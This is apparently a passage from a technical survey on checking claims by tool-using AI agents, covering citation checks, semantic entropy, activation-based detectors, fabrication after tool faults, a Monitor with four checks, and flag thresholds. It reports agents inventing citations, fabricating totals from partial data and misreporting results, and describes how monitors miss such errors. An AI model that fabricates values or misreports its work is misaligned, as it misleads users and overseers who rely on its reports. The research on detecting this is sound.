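| Seek outside evidence | Ask the finance department for its September total | The result depends on the source |

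Removing the comparison is the simplest choice because the user never asked for it. If the user wants it, the harness can run the September query, and code can compare the two totals.

Even if the new query supports the comparison, the checker should keep the original verdict and record the new call as a later event. Otherwise, lucky guesses will make the agent look more careful than it was.

### Three tests for a citation

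The model writes its own citations, so a citation alone is not evidence for a claim. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) therefore separates "cited", which records what the agent asserted, from "supported", which records what an annotator or judge decided.

| Test | How to check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Fetch the address or look up the title | The agent may have cited a real page from memory |
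| The agent opened it | Find the call that fetched the page | The agent may have misread the page |
| It says what the agent claims | Compare the claim with the text the tool returned | The page itself may be wrong |

#### Does the source exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested the web addresses that language models had cited. When a request failed, they looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not. Across ten older models and research agents, they classified between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses as invented. Amani and colleagues, who used similar categories, found only 1% to 2%.

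The test can misclassify a real page as invented because the archive has not saved every page. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a citation that looked invented only because a government site had gone offline. Sites may also block automated visitors. *LongSearchEval* (2026) has a separate category for pages that its verifier could not reach, so that a timeout does not count as a fabrication.

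A checker that has the trace can avoid much of this uncertainty. *Wayfinder* (2026) describes an agent system that keeps a citation only if the document's identifier appears in a tool output.

Models can also check their own links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, and the share of dead links in their answers fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

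#### Did the agent open it?

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) counts how many of their cited pages two models opened while writing 65 research reports each. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of 496 (19%). For the rest, it relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%), but this figure covers only explicit page requests, and its search tool also returns page content that the researchers could not see.

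When an agent reports a fact from a page it never opened, the excerpt it saw may contain that fact, but it can also omit a qualification further down the page. Singha Roy and colleagues had a judge model rate how far each report's conclusions went beyond the cited documents. It rated 29% of Luna's conclusions and 61% of Sonnet 5's as materially overstated. When the models received the full documents and an instruction to match their wording to the evidence, these shares fell to 12% and 25%. Either one alone helped much less. The ratings are approximate, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

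#### Does it say what the agent claims?

Many citations lead to a working page on the right topic that does not support the stated facts. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested citations from 14 models on research questions. Code checked whether each link worked, and a judge model checked whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the stated facts. These are five of the results:

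| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A user who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic could easily conclude that the citation is sound, even if the page does not support the claim. When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

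The test behind the last column may be too harsh. If a passage has one citation at the end, the test applies that citation to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the agent may have taken from elsewhere. Cases where the judge was uncertain also count as failures.

A claim can also fail this test even though the trace supports it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared sentences in research reports with the material each agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its input did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing or incomplete list of sources. Amani and colleagues found that on three platforms, 14% to 53% of claims matched a page that the search had returned but the answer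 did not cite. A checker should therefore search the rest of the trace before it labels a badly cited claim unsupported.

#### Invented references in papers and court filings

Published papers rarely come with a trace, so outsiders usually have to start by checking whether a reference exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real titles always fail to match, so they counted only failures above the rate from before language models spread. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August 2025, the estimated share of references that were invented ranged from 0.21% in bioRxiv, a collection of biology preprints, to 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. When bioRxiv preprints with such references later appeared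 in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

Smaller counts also show an increase. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Some of these references may not have come from language models, since people can invent them too.

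The same problem occurs in court filings, though these studies do not measure how often. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Automated reference checkers are not reliable enough to settle such cases. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 71 sound references and 33 faulty ones. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references, 20, but caught only 18 of the faulty ones. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Science at LLM Speed* that the machine learning conference ICLR had at least three people review every case before rejecting a paper for an invented reference.

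### Searching for outside evidence

If neither the trace nor a citation supports a claim, a checker can look for new evidence. A search-based fact checker such as SAFE has a model write search queries for the claim, read the results and decide whether they support it. This works for public facts, such as a company's annual revenue, but not for the September refunds, which are in a private database.

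The verdict depends on which pages the search engine returns. Amani and colleagues found that the search engines behind the four chat services returned an average of only 5 to 14 results per query. Ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were the most frequent sources for both services but were absent from Claude's results. Two checkers with the same instructions could therefore reach different verdicts if they used different search engines.

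Searching does not always make answers more accurate. Amani and colleagues took questions for which a model had chosen to search and asked them again with search turned off. GPT-5.3's factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 3.29 to 3.41.

Meiklejohn suggests asking what information a check adds that the process that produced the result didn't have. If the checker sends the agent's own query to the same search engine, it will probably find the same pages and may repeat the agent's mistake. A different search engine helps, and an original document, such as a company's accounts, is better than an article about it.

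### When several pages are one source

Three websites that report the same claim may all have copied one news agency story. The claim then has only one source, though a fact checker may accept it more readily because three websites report it. Epistemic Guard, the software that checks reports of completed actions, also has a tool that groups such copies before counting sources.

The tool measures how much wording two pages share, in part by comparing runs of consecutive words. One of its thresholds is that at least 25% of the pages' distinct three-word runs appear in both. For example, a 20-word sentence contains 18 such runs. Changing three widely spaced words alters 9 of them, so the two versions share 9 of 27 distinct runs, or 33%. Changing six words can alter all 18, leaving none in common.

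Maxwell tested the tool on groups of copied pages that had undergone increasing amounts of editing.

| Share of the text changed | Groups recognized as one source |
|---|---|
| About 15% | 100% |
| About 30% | 40% |
| About 45% | 0% |
| Over 80% | 0% |

The tool can therefore recognize reprints with a new headline or a few altered words, but not articles that a journalist or a language model has rewritten. For those, a checker has to look at where each article got its information. If all three articles credit the same agency or report, the checker should read that source and count it once.

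### Checking without outside evidence

Some methods look for signs that the model is guessing, either in how its answers vary or in the numbers it computes while writing. These methods can run without a source, but their results do not count as support for a claim.

#### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the measure used by Farquhar and colleagues, is based on asking the model the same question several times. A language model groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. "October was higher" and "September was lower" would be in one cluster despite their different wording. In its simplest form, the entropy is:

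H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here *p(c)* is the share of answers in cluster *c*, and the sum covers all clusters. Suppose the refund agent's model answers ten times how October compared with September:

| Meaning | Answers | p(c) | −p(c) ln p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October was higher | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| October was lower | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| They were about the same | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1.0** | **0.90** |

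The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. A value of 0.90 suggests that the model is guessing, but an operator would have to set the threshold for flagging an answer by testing the model on questions with known answers.

Measuring entropy across sampled answers does not detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the model assumes that refunds always rise in the fall, it may answer "October was higher" all ten times. The entropy is then 0, although the model has no data for September. Taking a hundred samples would not help, because the same assumption would affect every answer.

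In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) had three small models produce each tool call three times and flagged calls that varied. Almost all the flagged calls were wrong. But the method missed 21% of the wrong calls from GPT-OSS-20B, about 27% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and more than half of those from Qwen-7B, probably because the models often made the same mistake each time.

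#### Detectors that read internal activations

Healy and colleagues compared their own detector against resampling. The detector reads a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while generating text.

1. The model writes a tool call.
2. Software takes the activations from the model's last layer at the start of the tool's name, across the arguments (as an average) and at the closing bracket.
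3. A small neural network converts these numbers into a probability that the call is wrong.
4. If the probability is above a threshold, the harness can block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

To train the network, the researchers removed the correct call from recorded conversations, had the model write its own, and labeled the model's call wrong if the tool or the arguments differed from the original.

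The detector's highest accuracy was 86.4%, on GPT-OSS-20B, but most calls were correct, so accepting every call would also be right most of the time. The third column below shows the accuracy of accepting every call.

| Model | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting every call | Bad calls the detector caught | Bad calls resampling caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 79% |
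| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 44–45% |

Healy and colleagues report that their detector catches more bad calls than resampling for all three models. However, the detection rates they compare are averages over good and bad calls. For bad calls alone, the detector did better only on Qwen-7B, where accepting every call would have been more accurate overall than using the detector. The comparison is also rough, because the published figures imply that the two methods were tested on different proportions of bad calls for Llama and Qwen.

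The detector's main advantage is speed. It needs no extra samples and can stop a bad call before the tool runs. But it requires access to the model's activations, which commercial providers generally do not offer. It also works on the text of a call, so it helps little with the September claim, where the agent made no call.

### How people check answers

A person often checks the claims that the trace cannot settle. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use language models for their own work. The participants thought aloud for 30 minutes and then answered questions about what they had done.

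Participants were most likely to check an answer when it conflicted with something they already knew. Prior knowledge helped experts notice small errors, while people new to a topic often accepted what they read. Six participants noticed inaccuracies but let them stand, usually because the detail did not matter for the task. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other research, by which time an early error may already have influenced their thinking.

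One successful check could also lead people to check less afterwards. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up a new one, found it in the source and did not check the next two. Nine participants said they did not trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful.

Some of the participants' methods failed. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Others searched a paper for a phrase from the answer and found nothing, because the model had reworded it. Another discarded a paper because a label wrongly described it as a systematic review.

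Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common these habits are, and most participants were doctoral students. The study probably also underestimates how often people skip checks, since they rarely mention checks they never considered.

Checking would be easier if users didn't have to search for the evidence. *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, a proposal on an online forum, would have the model answer with an exact quotation from an original source, which the user could expand to see in context. A second, simpler model would check the transcription, and the interface would label the first model's own inferences as inferences. For a tool-using agent, the quotation could be text from the trace, such as the error message from the refund agent's email call.

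Commenters objected that some chat services limit the length of quotations for copyright reasons, and that many questions call for an explanation or synthesis that no source contains. The proposal's author replied that the model could write the synthesis first and then check each part against quoted sources. The refund agent's September comparison would fail that check, because the agent had nothing to quote.

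## When the tool result is wrong, incomplete or ignored

The refund agent's claim of 20 refunds agrees with the trace but is false. October had 31 refunds over $100, and the tool's row limit cut off 11 of them. Correcting the agent's arithmetic would not fix the total either, since the 20 rows add up to $3,140 and the full October total was $4,905.

Comparing the claim with the trace cannot reveal this error. If October had really had only those 20 refunds, the whole trace would have been the same. A checker that reads only the trace therefore has to give the same verdict whether the claim is true or false, even if the tool result is signed.

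Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes the same fault in a working research assistant for a historical archive. When an agent searched for documents from 1920, the tool's reply began "Found 20 document(s)" and listed them. The archive held 4,772 documents for that year, but the tool fetched at most 20 and its reply omitted this limit.

A language model acting as verifier misses the same errors. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers, such as one stating that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. When the output had its original wording, the models accepted the false answer in all 90 judgments. When the output stated what it had left out, for instance that these were the first 20 of 4,772 documents, they rejected it in all 90.

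What the verifier is asked also matters. In a second test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had written. Verifiers that saw only the tool's output accepted 98% of them, even when asked whether the answer was correct. Verifiers that were also given the missing facts accepted 61% when asked only whether the answer was supported, and none when asked whether it was correct.

### Partial data and fabricated answers

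*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often faulty tool results lead to wrong answers. The agents worked with real files and access permissions, real databases, a local web server and a command line. Each of the 30 tasks had a known correct answer and a second way to reach it if the first failed. Software caused one of nine types of fault at a chosen tool call.

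Four agents, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs of this kind. A judge model compared each final answer with the correct one. It labeled an answer "fabricated" if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and "honest failure" if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. The table shows six of the nine faults.

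| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, returned as a success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| File permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

The agents usually reported the problem when a file was off limits, but they often treated partial data as complete. In one run, an agent that had to find the total revenue received only half of the rows, added them up and reported $32,000. The true figure was $48,750.

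That answer is false but grounded in the trace, so it is not a confabulation. Kaynar and colleagues still count it as fabrication because they compare answers with the truth, not with the trace. Their 38.3% therefore includes both confabulations and grounded but false answers. It probably also understates the effect of missing data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the tool had returned only a single row.

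DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs overall, compared with 19% to 26% for the other three agents. Its rate was 27.2% in runs with partial data.

#### Silent ingestion

In what Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion", an agent accepts faulty data without repeating the tool call or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on that data. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

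Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. These data don't fit the explanation that agents fabricate after many failed attempts, when they are running out of steps. They also don't show that retrying prevents fabrication. A truncated result never fails visibly, so all the runs with truncated results fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate.

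Kaynar and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further experiment, in which they changed only what the call returned and kept the task, the tool and the position of the fault the same.

| Content returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A notice that the data are unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

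A notice that the data were unavailable mostly led to more correct answers and hardly changed the share of honest failures. Presumably the agent then looked for the other route, which it had no obvious reason to do with partial data. The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the notice, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% and 33%.

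### The Monitor and its four checks

Kaynar and colleagues also built a Monitor to reduce fabrication. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step after the first error in a run and can send the agent corrective instructions up to five times. The agent's final answer then goes through four checks.

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
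2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result, then checks again.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task calls for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, so correct totals get through.
4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

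After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer and submit it once more. The researchers used code for most of the checks because an earlier version, which only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, often rejected correct answers. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

With the Monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. When the Monitor ran without its drift check, the figures were 13.4% and 54.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The recomputation check sometimes rejected correct answers because it got the task's requirements wrong, for example when a total had to be converted into another unit.

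The Monitor helped much less on partial data, lowering fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of these 324 runs, because only an error triggers it and a truncated result does not produce one. When it did check an answer, a total computed from the truncated rows matched those rows.

The same would happen in the refund run. The failed email would activate the Monitor, and the recomputation check would reject $3,410. The agent could then submit $3,140, which would pass, although it is $1,765 short of the October total.

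#### Written reasoning and instructions to be honest

Kaynar and colleagues repeated the original runs without letting the agents write out their reasoning before acting. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Writing out its reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

Instructing the agent to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the agent was denied access to a file. With partial data, the rate barely changed (38% before, 40% after), since an agent that treats partial data as complete has nothing to report as unavailable.

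*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that dishonest answers fell tenfold with a prompt that also makes the agent output a flag when a tool fails. An instruction is most likely to help in the situation tested, where the failed call returned nothing usable and the agent had no other way to get the value. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks audited in the paper specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

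### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, directly measured whether agents detect faults in tool results. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking and stock trading. The study used three loud faults, in which the tool returned an explicit error, and one quiet fault, in which it returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

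A judge model read what the agent wrote after the call and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault, 58.8% with a quiet fault and 26.8% in which the call had worked normally. Some of the apparent detections of quiet faults may therefore have been coincidence.

Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The lower rate of noticing seems to conflict with Kaynar and colleagues' finding that written reasoning reduces fabrication, but they tested the same models with and without reasoning, while Kraishan compared models that also differ in training. Kraishan's judge also considered only what the agent wrote after the call, so a model that noticed a fault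 but did not mention it would count as having missed it.

Telling agents in the prompt to check every result had no measurable effect. The detection rate for quiet faults was 60.6% without this instruction and 59.6% with it, though the test covered only one pair of models.

A quiet fault can also leave the final environment state unaffected. After a wrong result, agents reached the same final state as in a normal run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two normal runs. A wrong value that an agent only reads may change what the agent tells the user without changing any record, so checking the records afterwards would not reveal the error.

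### When a wrong result replaces a correct answer

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reject a wrong tool result when they know enough to recognize the error. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a sub-agent that summarized documents and a tool that ran code, and replaced the relevant part of each result with plausible but false information. For example, the search results for a question about the German chancellor named a former one. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool.

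| Tool | False content in the final answer | Same, when the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after receiving altered search results. Plainly unrelated false content, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, still reached the final answer in 12.6% of cases. Newer and larger models did somewhat better. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

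Across search and code, the agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content. However, when Qwen3-235B repeated a false result from the code tool, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and included the correct value 64% of the time. An operator who stores the reasoning could search it for mentions of a conflict and send those answers to a reviewer. This would work less well for GPT-5.4-mini, whose published reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in only 4% of such runs.

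The way the result reaches the model can also matter. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false calculations when these came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output as text. Yang and colleagues caution that the two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had access to tools. For search results and summaries, adoption rates differed little between the conditions.

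A comparison with the trace accepts an answer that repeats a false tool result and flags a correct one given from memory.

### When the model ignores the tool

The opposite error occurs when a tool returns the right value and the model reports a different one. Soni (2026) tested for this in *ToolFailBench*, an ICML workshop paper, with 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each task, the tool returned a value, such as an unexpected share price, that differed from the one a model had probably memorized. The correct response was to call the tool and report its value.

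The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, did this in 86.3% of the tasks. In most failures, the model did not call the tool. Seventeen of the models failed to call it in 12% to 29% of tasks, and called it but ignored its result in fewer than 6%. The other two, both older Llama models, ignored the result in 11% and 30% of tasks.

Finance had the highest rate of ignored results, with a median of 12.2% under a rule-based check, compared with 0.7% for cybersecurity. This may be because models have memorized many share prices and company valuations, but Soni does not claim to know where the wrong values came from. The rule-based check wrongly fails some answers that correctly paraphrase the tool's value.

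Comparing the answer with the trace works well here because the two disagree. But the label "contradicted" means only that they disagree, and outside a test the tool may be wrong rather than the answer. If the refund agent had somehow known about all 31 refunds and reported them, the checker would have labeled a true claim "contradicted".

### When fault injection is valid evidence

All of these studies inserted faults on purpose. An agent that repeats an inserted error has clearly passed it on, but it has ignored contrary evidence only if that evidence reached it in time. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passing on an error from ignoring evidence against it.

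In one of their tests, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it as it was. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again. If it tells the user that the flight has been changed without looking, it has trusted a false confirmation. If it has already looked and received the old flight details, it has disregarded evidence. The second conclusion requires

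T_E < T_S

where *T_E* is the step at which sufficient contrary evidence has reached the agent and *T_S* is the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty result, concern the same item and request, and be unaffected by the inserted fault. The agent must also be able to recognize the contradiction from what it has been told about the task and its tools.

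In 101 of 141 runs with this fault, the agent relied on the false confirmation. The agent received contrary evidence before relying on it in 17 of those runs, afterwards in 27, and never in 57. The 101 runs show that false confirmations spread easily, but only the 17 show agents disregarding evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the confirmation in all 30 of its runs and received no contrary evidence in any of them.

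By this standard, the Kaynar study shows how often partial data lead to wrong answers, but not how often agents overlook a sign that data are missing. In Yang's study, the contrary evidence was often the model's own knowledge, which does not appear in the trace as a tool result.

He and colleagues also recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided an error, withdrew it later or repaired its effects. When contrary evidence arrived late, 26 of 27 agents stopped endorsing the false confirmation, but withdrawing it does not by itself change the customer's flight. Automated scoring must also be tested. One of the best methods they tried detected reliance on a fault with an F1 of 82%, but found the exact step where it began in only 51% of cases.

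### Defenses and their limits

#### Row counts and completeness markers

The refund tool could return the note "20 of 31 rows" along with the rows. Jeffries tested this kind of wording by having three current models answer questions from tool output that either stated a limitation or left it out.

| Limitation | Unjustified claims when left out | Unjustified claims when stated |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
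| The list of results was cut short | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| The number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

The fuller wording also included instructions, such as not to cite a page number without checking it, so the improvement does not come from disclosure alone. Jeffries chose the cases from known faults, and the agents could not make further calls, so the rates do not show how common these errors are in practice. The last row shows that some confusions need a different remedy, such as having the software reject a document number entered in place of a scan number.

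A truncation marker does not supply the missing rows, and *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* notes that agents rarely request the rest of a long result. *TurnCost* recommends including a way to retrieve whatever was removed. Having the database compute a count or total over all matching rows is safer than having the agent work it out from a partial list.

Sometimes the tool cannot detect that data are missing. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, found that completeness was the most common problem area, often because the underlying service offered only part of its data. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a job search service that returns no results and no error for "internship" because it does not recognize the term. If an agent then reports "there are no internships", the empty, error-free result supports the claim. A published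 list of accepted terms that software can check before the call would prevent this.

If a tool has no marker, an operator can look for signs of a limit. A result with exactly 20, 50 or 100 rows is suspicious, especially if the same number recurs in other runs. The checker can also split the query. If it queries each half of October separately, and neither half has more than 20 refunds, it will receive all 31.

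Finding such limits in advance is better still. Jeffries published a prompt that has a coding agent compare what each tool does with the information in its output to the model. This comparison revealed an undisclosed limit in each of two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. In Hermes, a file search cut long lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

#### Range and consistency checks

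Code can test whether a tool result is plausible before the agent uses it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) derives rules for this from normal runs or from published data formats. Typical rules require that a price is positive, that an order status comes from a known list, or that a payment equals the sum of its items. In one test, the rules caught 79.6% of inserted faults and flagged 1.4% of sound results.

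The detection rate fell to about 46% on faults modeled on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the types of rules. In one of the two test groups, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults that appeared in structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. The rules would not catch the refund tool's limit, because all 20 rows are valid, with positive amounts and dates in October.

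Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a note to each suspicious result, naming the problem and listing other tools the agent could use. This raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, removing the list of tools and leaving only the warning eliminated the gain.

Another approach measures how likely a returned text is, given the tool's format and the run so far. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* that this clearly reveals incomplete results but only some inconsistent ones. The incomplete results were faults inserted for the test. Missing data may be harder to detect when a tool always stops at 20 rows, since its shortened results look normal.

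#### A second source

A second source can reveal an error that the trace cannot, but repeating the refund query would only return the same 20 rows. The monthly total in the accounting system would be a better test, if it covers the same refunds. A disagreement between two sources doesn't show which is right, but the checker can report both figures and refer the discrepancy to a person to investigate.

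Telling the agent to look for a second source helps only a little. Yang and colleagues instructed six models to verify doubtful results with further tool calls. The share of false results they adopted fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Labeling search results as having low reliability lowered the share for search to 70.3%. An operator who needs a second source for important figures should therefore have the harness fetch it.

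#### Stating the scope of the data

"The refund tool returned 20 refunds" is a true claim about the tool result, whereas "There were 20 refunds" is a claim about October. Under Jeffries's grading, an agent could likewise write that its search had found 20 documents, but not that the archive contained only 20.

A checker can require more evidence for claims about everything in a category, which often contain words such as "all", "none" or "in total". The trace should show that the result behind such a claim was complete, for instance through a stated number of matches or a row count below a documented limit. Otherwise, the checker can mark the claim as supported by the tool result but of unknown completeness. An answer about refunds could then read: "The refund tool returned 20 October refunds over $100, totaling $3,140. It did not indicate whether there were more."

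A user can still overlook the second sentence, and another agent that reuses the figure may omit that sentence. Even when the archive tool labeled a page number as an estimate, the agents in Jeffries's test presented it as definite in 20% of their answers.

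## Acting on the results: thresholds, review and training

An operator who acts on a verifier's flags needs to know what share of them will be right. That share depends on how common confabulation is, as well as on the verifier. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers contain a confabulation. The table below applies SAURON's rates from Sanayei and colleagues' fault injection test and Epistemic Guard's rates on Maxwell's live traces. The last column repeats the SAURON calculation with 300 such answers instead of 30.

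| | SAURON's rates, 3% faulty | Epistemic Guard's rates, 3% faulty | SAURON's rates, 30% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 38% | 2% |
| Faulty answers flagged | 29 | 29 | 291 |
| Sound answers flagged | 19 | 369 | 14 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% (29 of 48) | 7% (29 of 398) | 95% (291 of 305) |

These rates come from different tests on different material, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not rank the two systems. The general formula is:

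share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of faulty answers, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. When faults are rare, *f* matters most, because it applies to nearly all answers.

A medical study shows the same effect with real errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each claim against passages from European treatment guidelines. Over all runs, it accepted 14,274 claims and flagged 606. The researchers audited every flag and found that only 284 (47%) pointed to real errors. The checker wrongly flagged only about 2% of the sound claims, but errors were so rare that these 322 wrong flags made up more than half of the total.

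### Setting a threshold

Many detectors return a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to raise a flag. HaluGate's threshold, for example, is 80%. A lower threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms.

Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a threshold. If 3% of answers are faulty, a verifier that never flags anything is 97% accurate. In *LUCID* (2026), a study of models that judge steps of reasoning, the methods that maximized accuracy detected no unsound steps. Giving the judge statistical feedback on its own ratings worked better, cutting false alarms from 144 to 76 while the judge still caught as many unsound steps.

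A better method is to compare costs. Let *L* be the cost of letting a fault through, divided by the cost of reviewing one flag. If reviewers recognize every real error, reviewing the flags is worthwhile when

*pdL* > *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If a missed fault costs ten times as much as a review and 3% of answers are faulty, 48 reviews at SAURON's rates would prevent losses equal to the cost of about 290 reviews. At Epistemic Guard's rates, preventing the same losses would take 398 reviews, so the operator would do better to ignore the flags. Reviewing them would save money only if a missed fault cost at least 14 times as much as a review.

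*RESCUE* (2026) made a similar calculation for robots. In one set of tasks, a monitor caught 88% of failures, but intervening on its alarms would have helped overall only with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The researchers had chosen a threshold meant to give 5%, and the actual rate was 7%, so intervening was worse overall than ignoring every alarm.

### Four responses to a flag

| Response | In the refund run | Cost if the flag is wrong |
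|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | Withhold it from the user | The user loses a sound answer |
| Return it to the agent | Report that the rows sum to $3,140 and ask for a revision | The agent may spoil a correct answer or repeat an action |
| Label it | Show "does not match the refund data" beside the total | The user doubts a correct figure |
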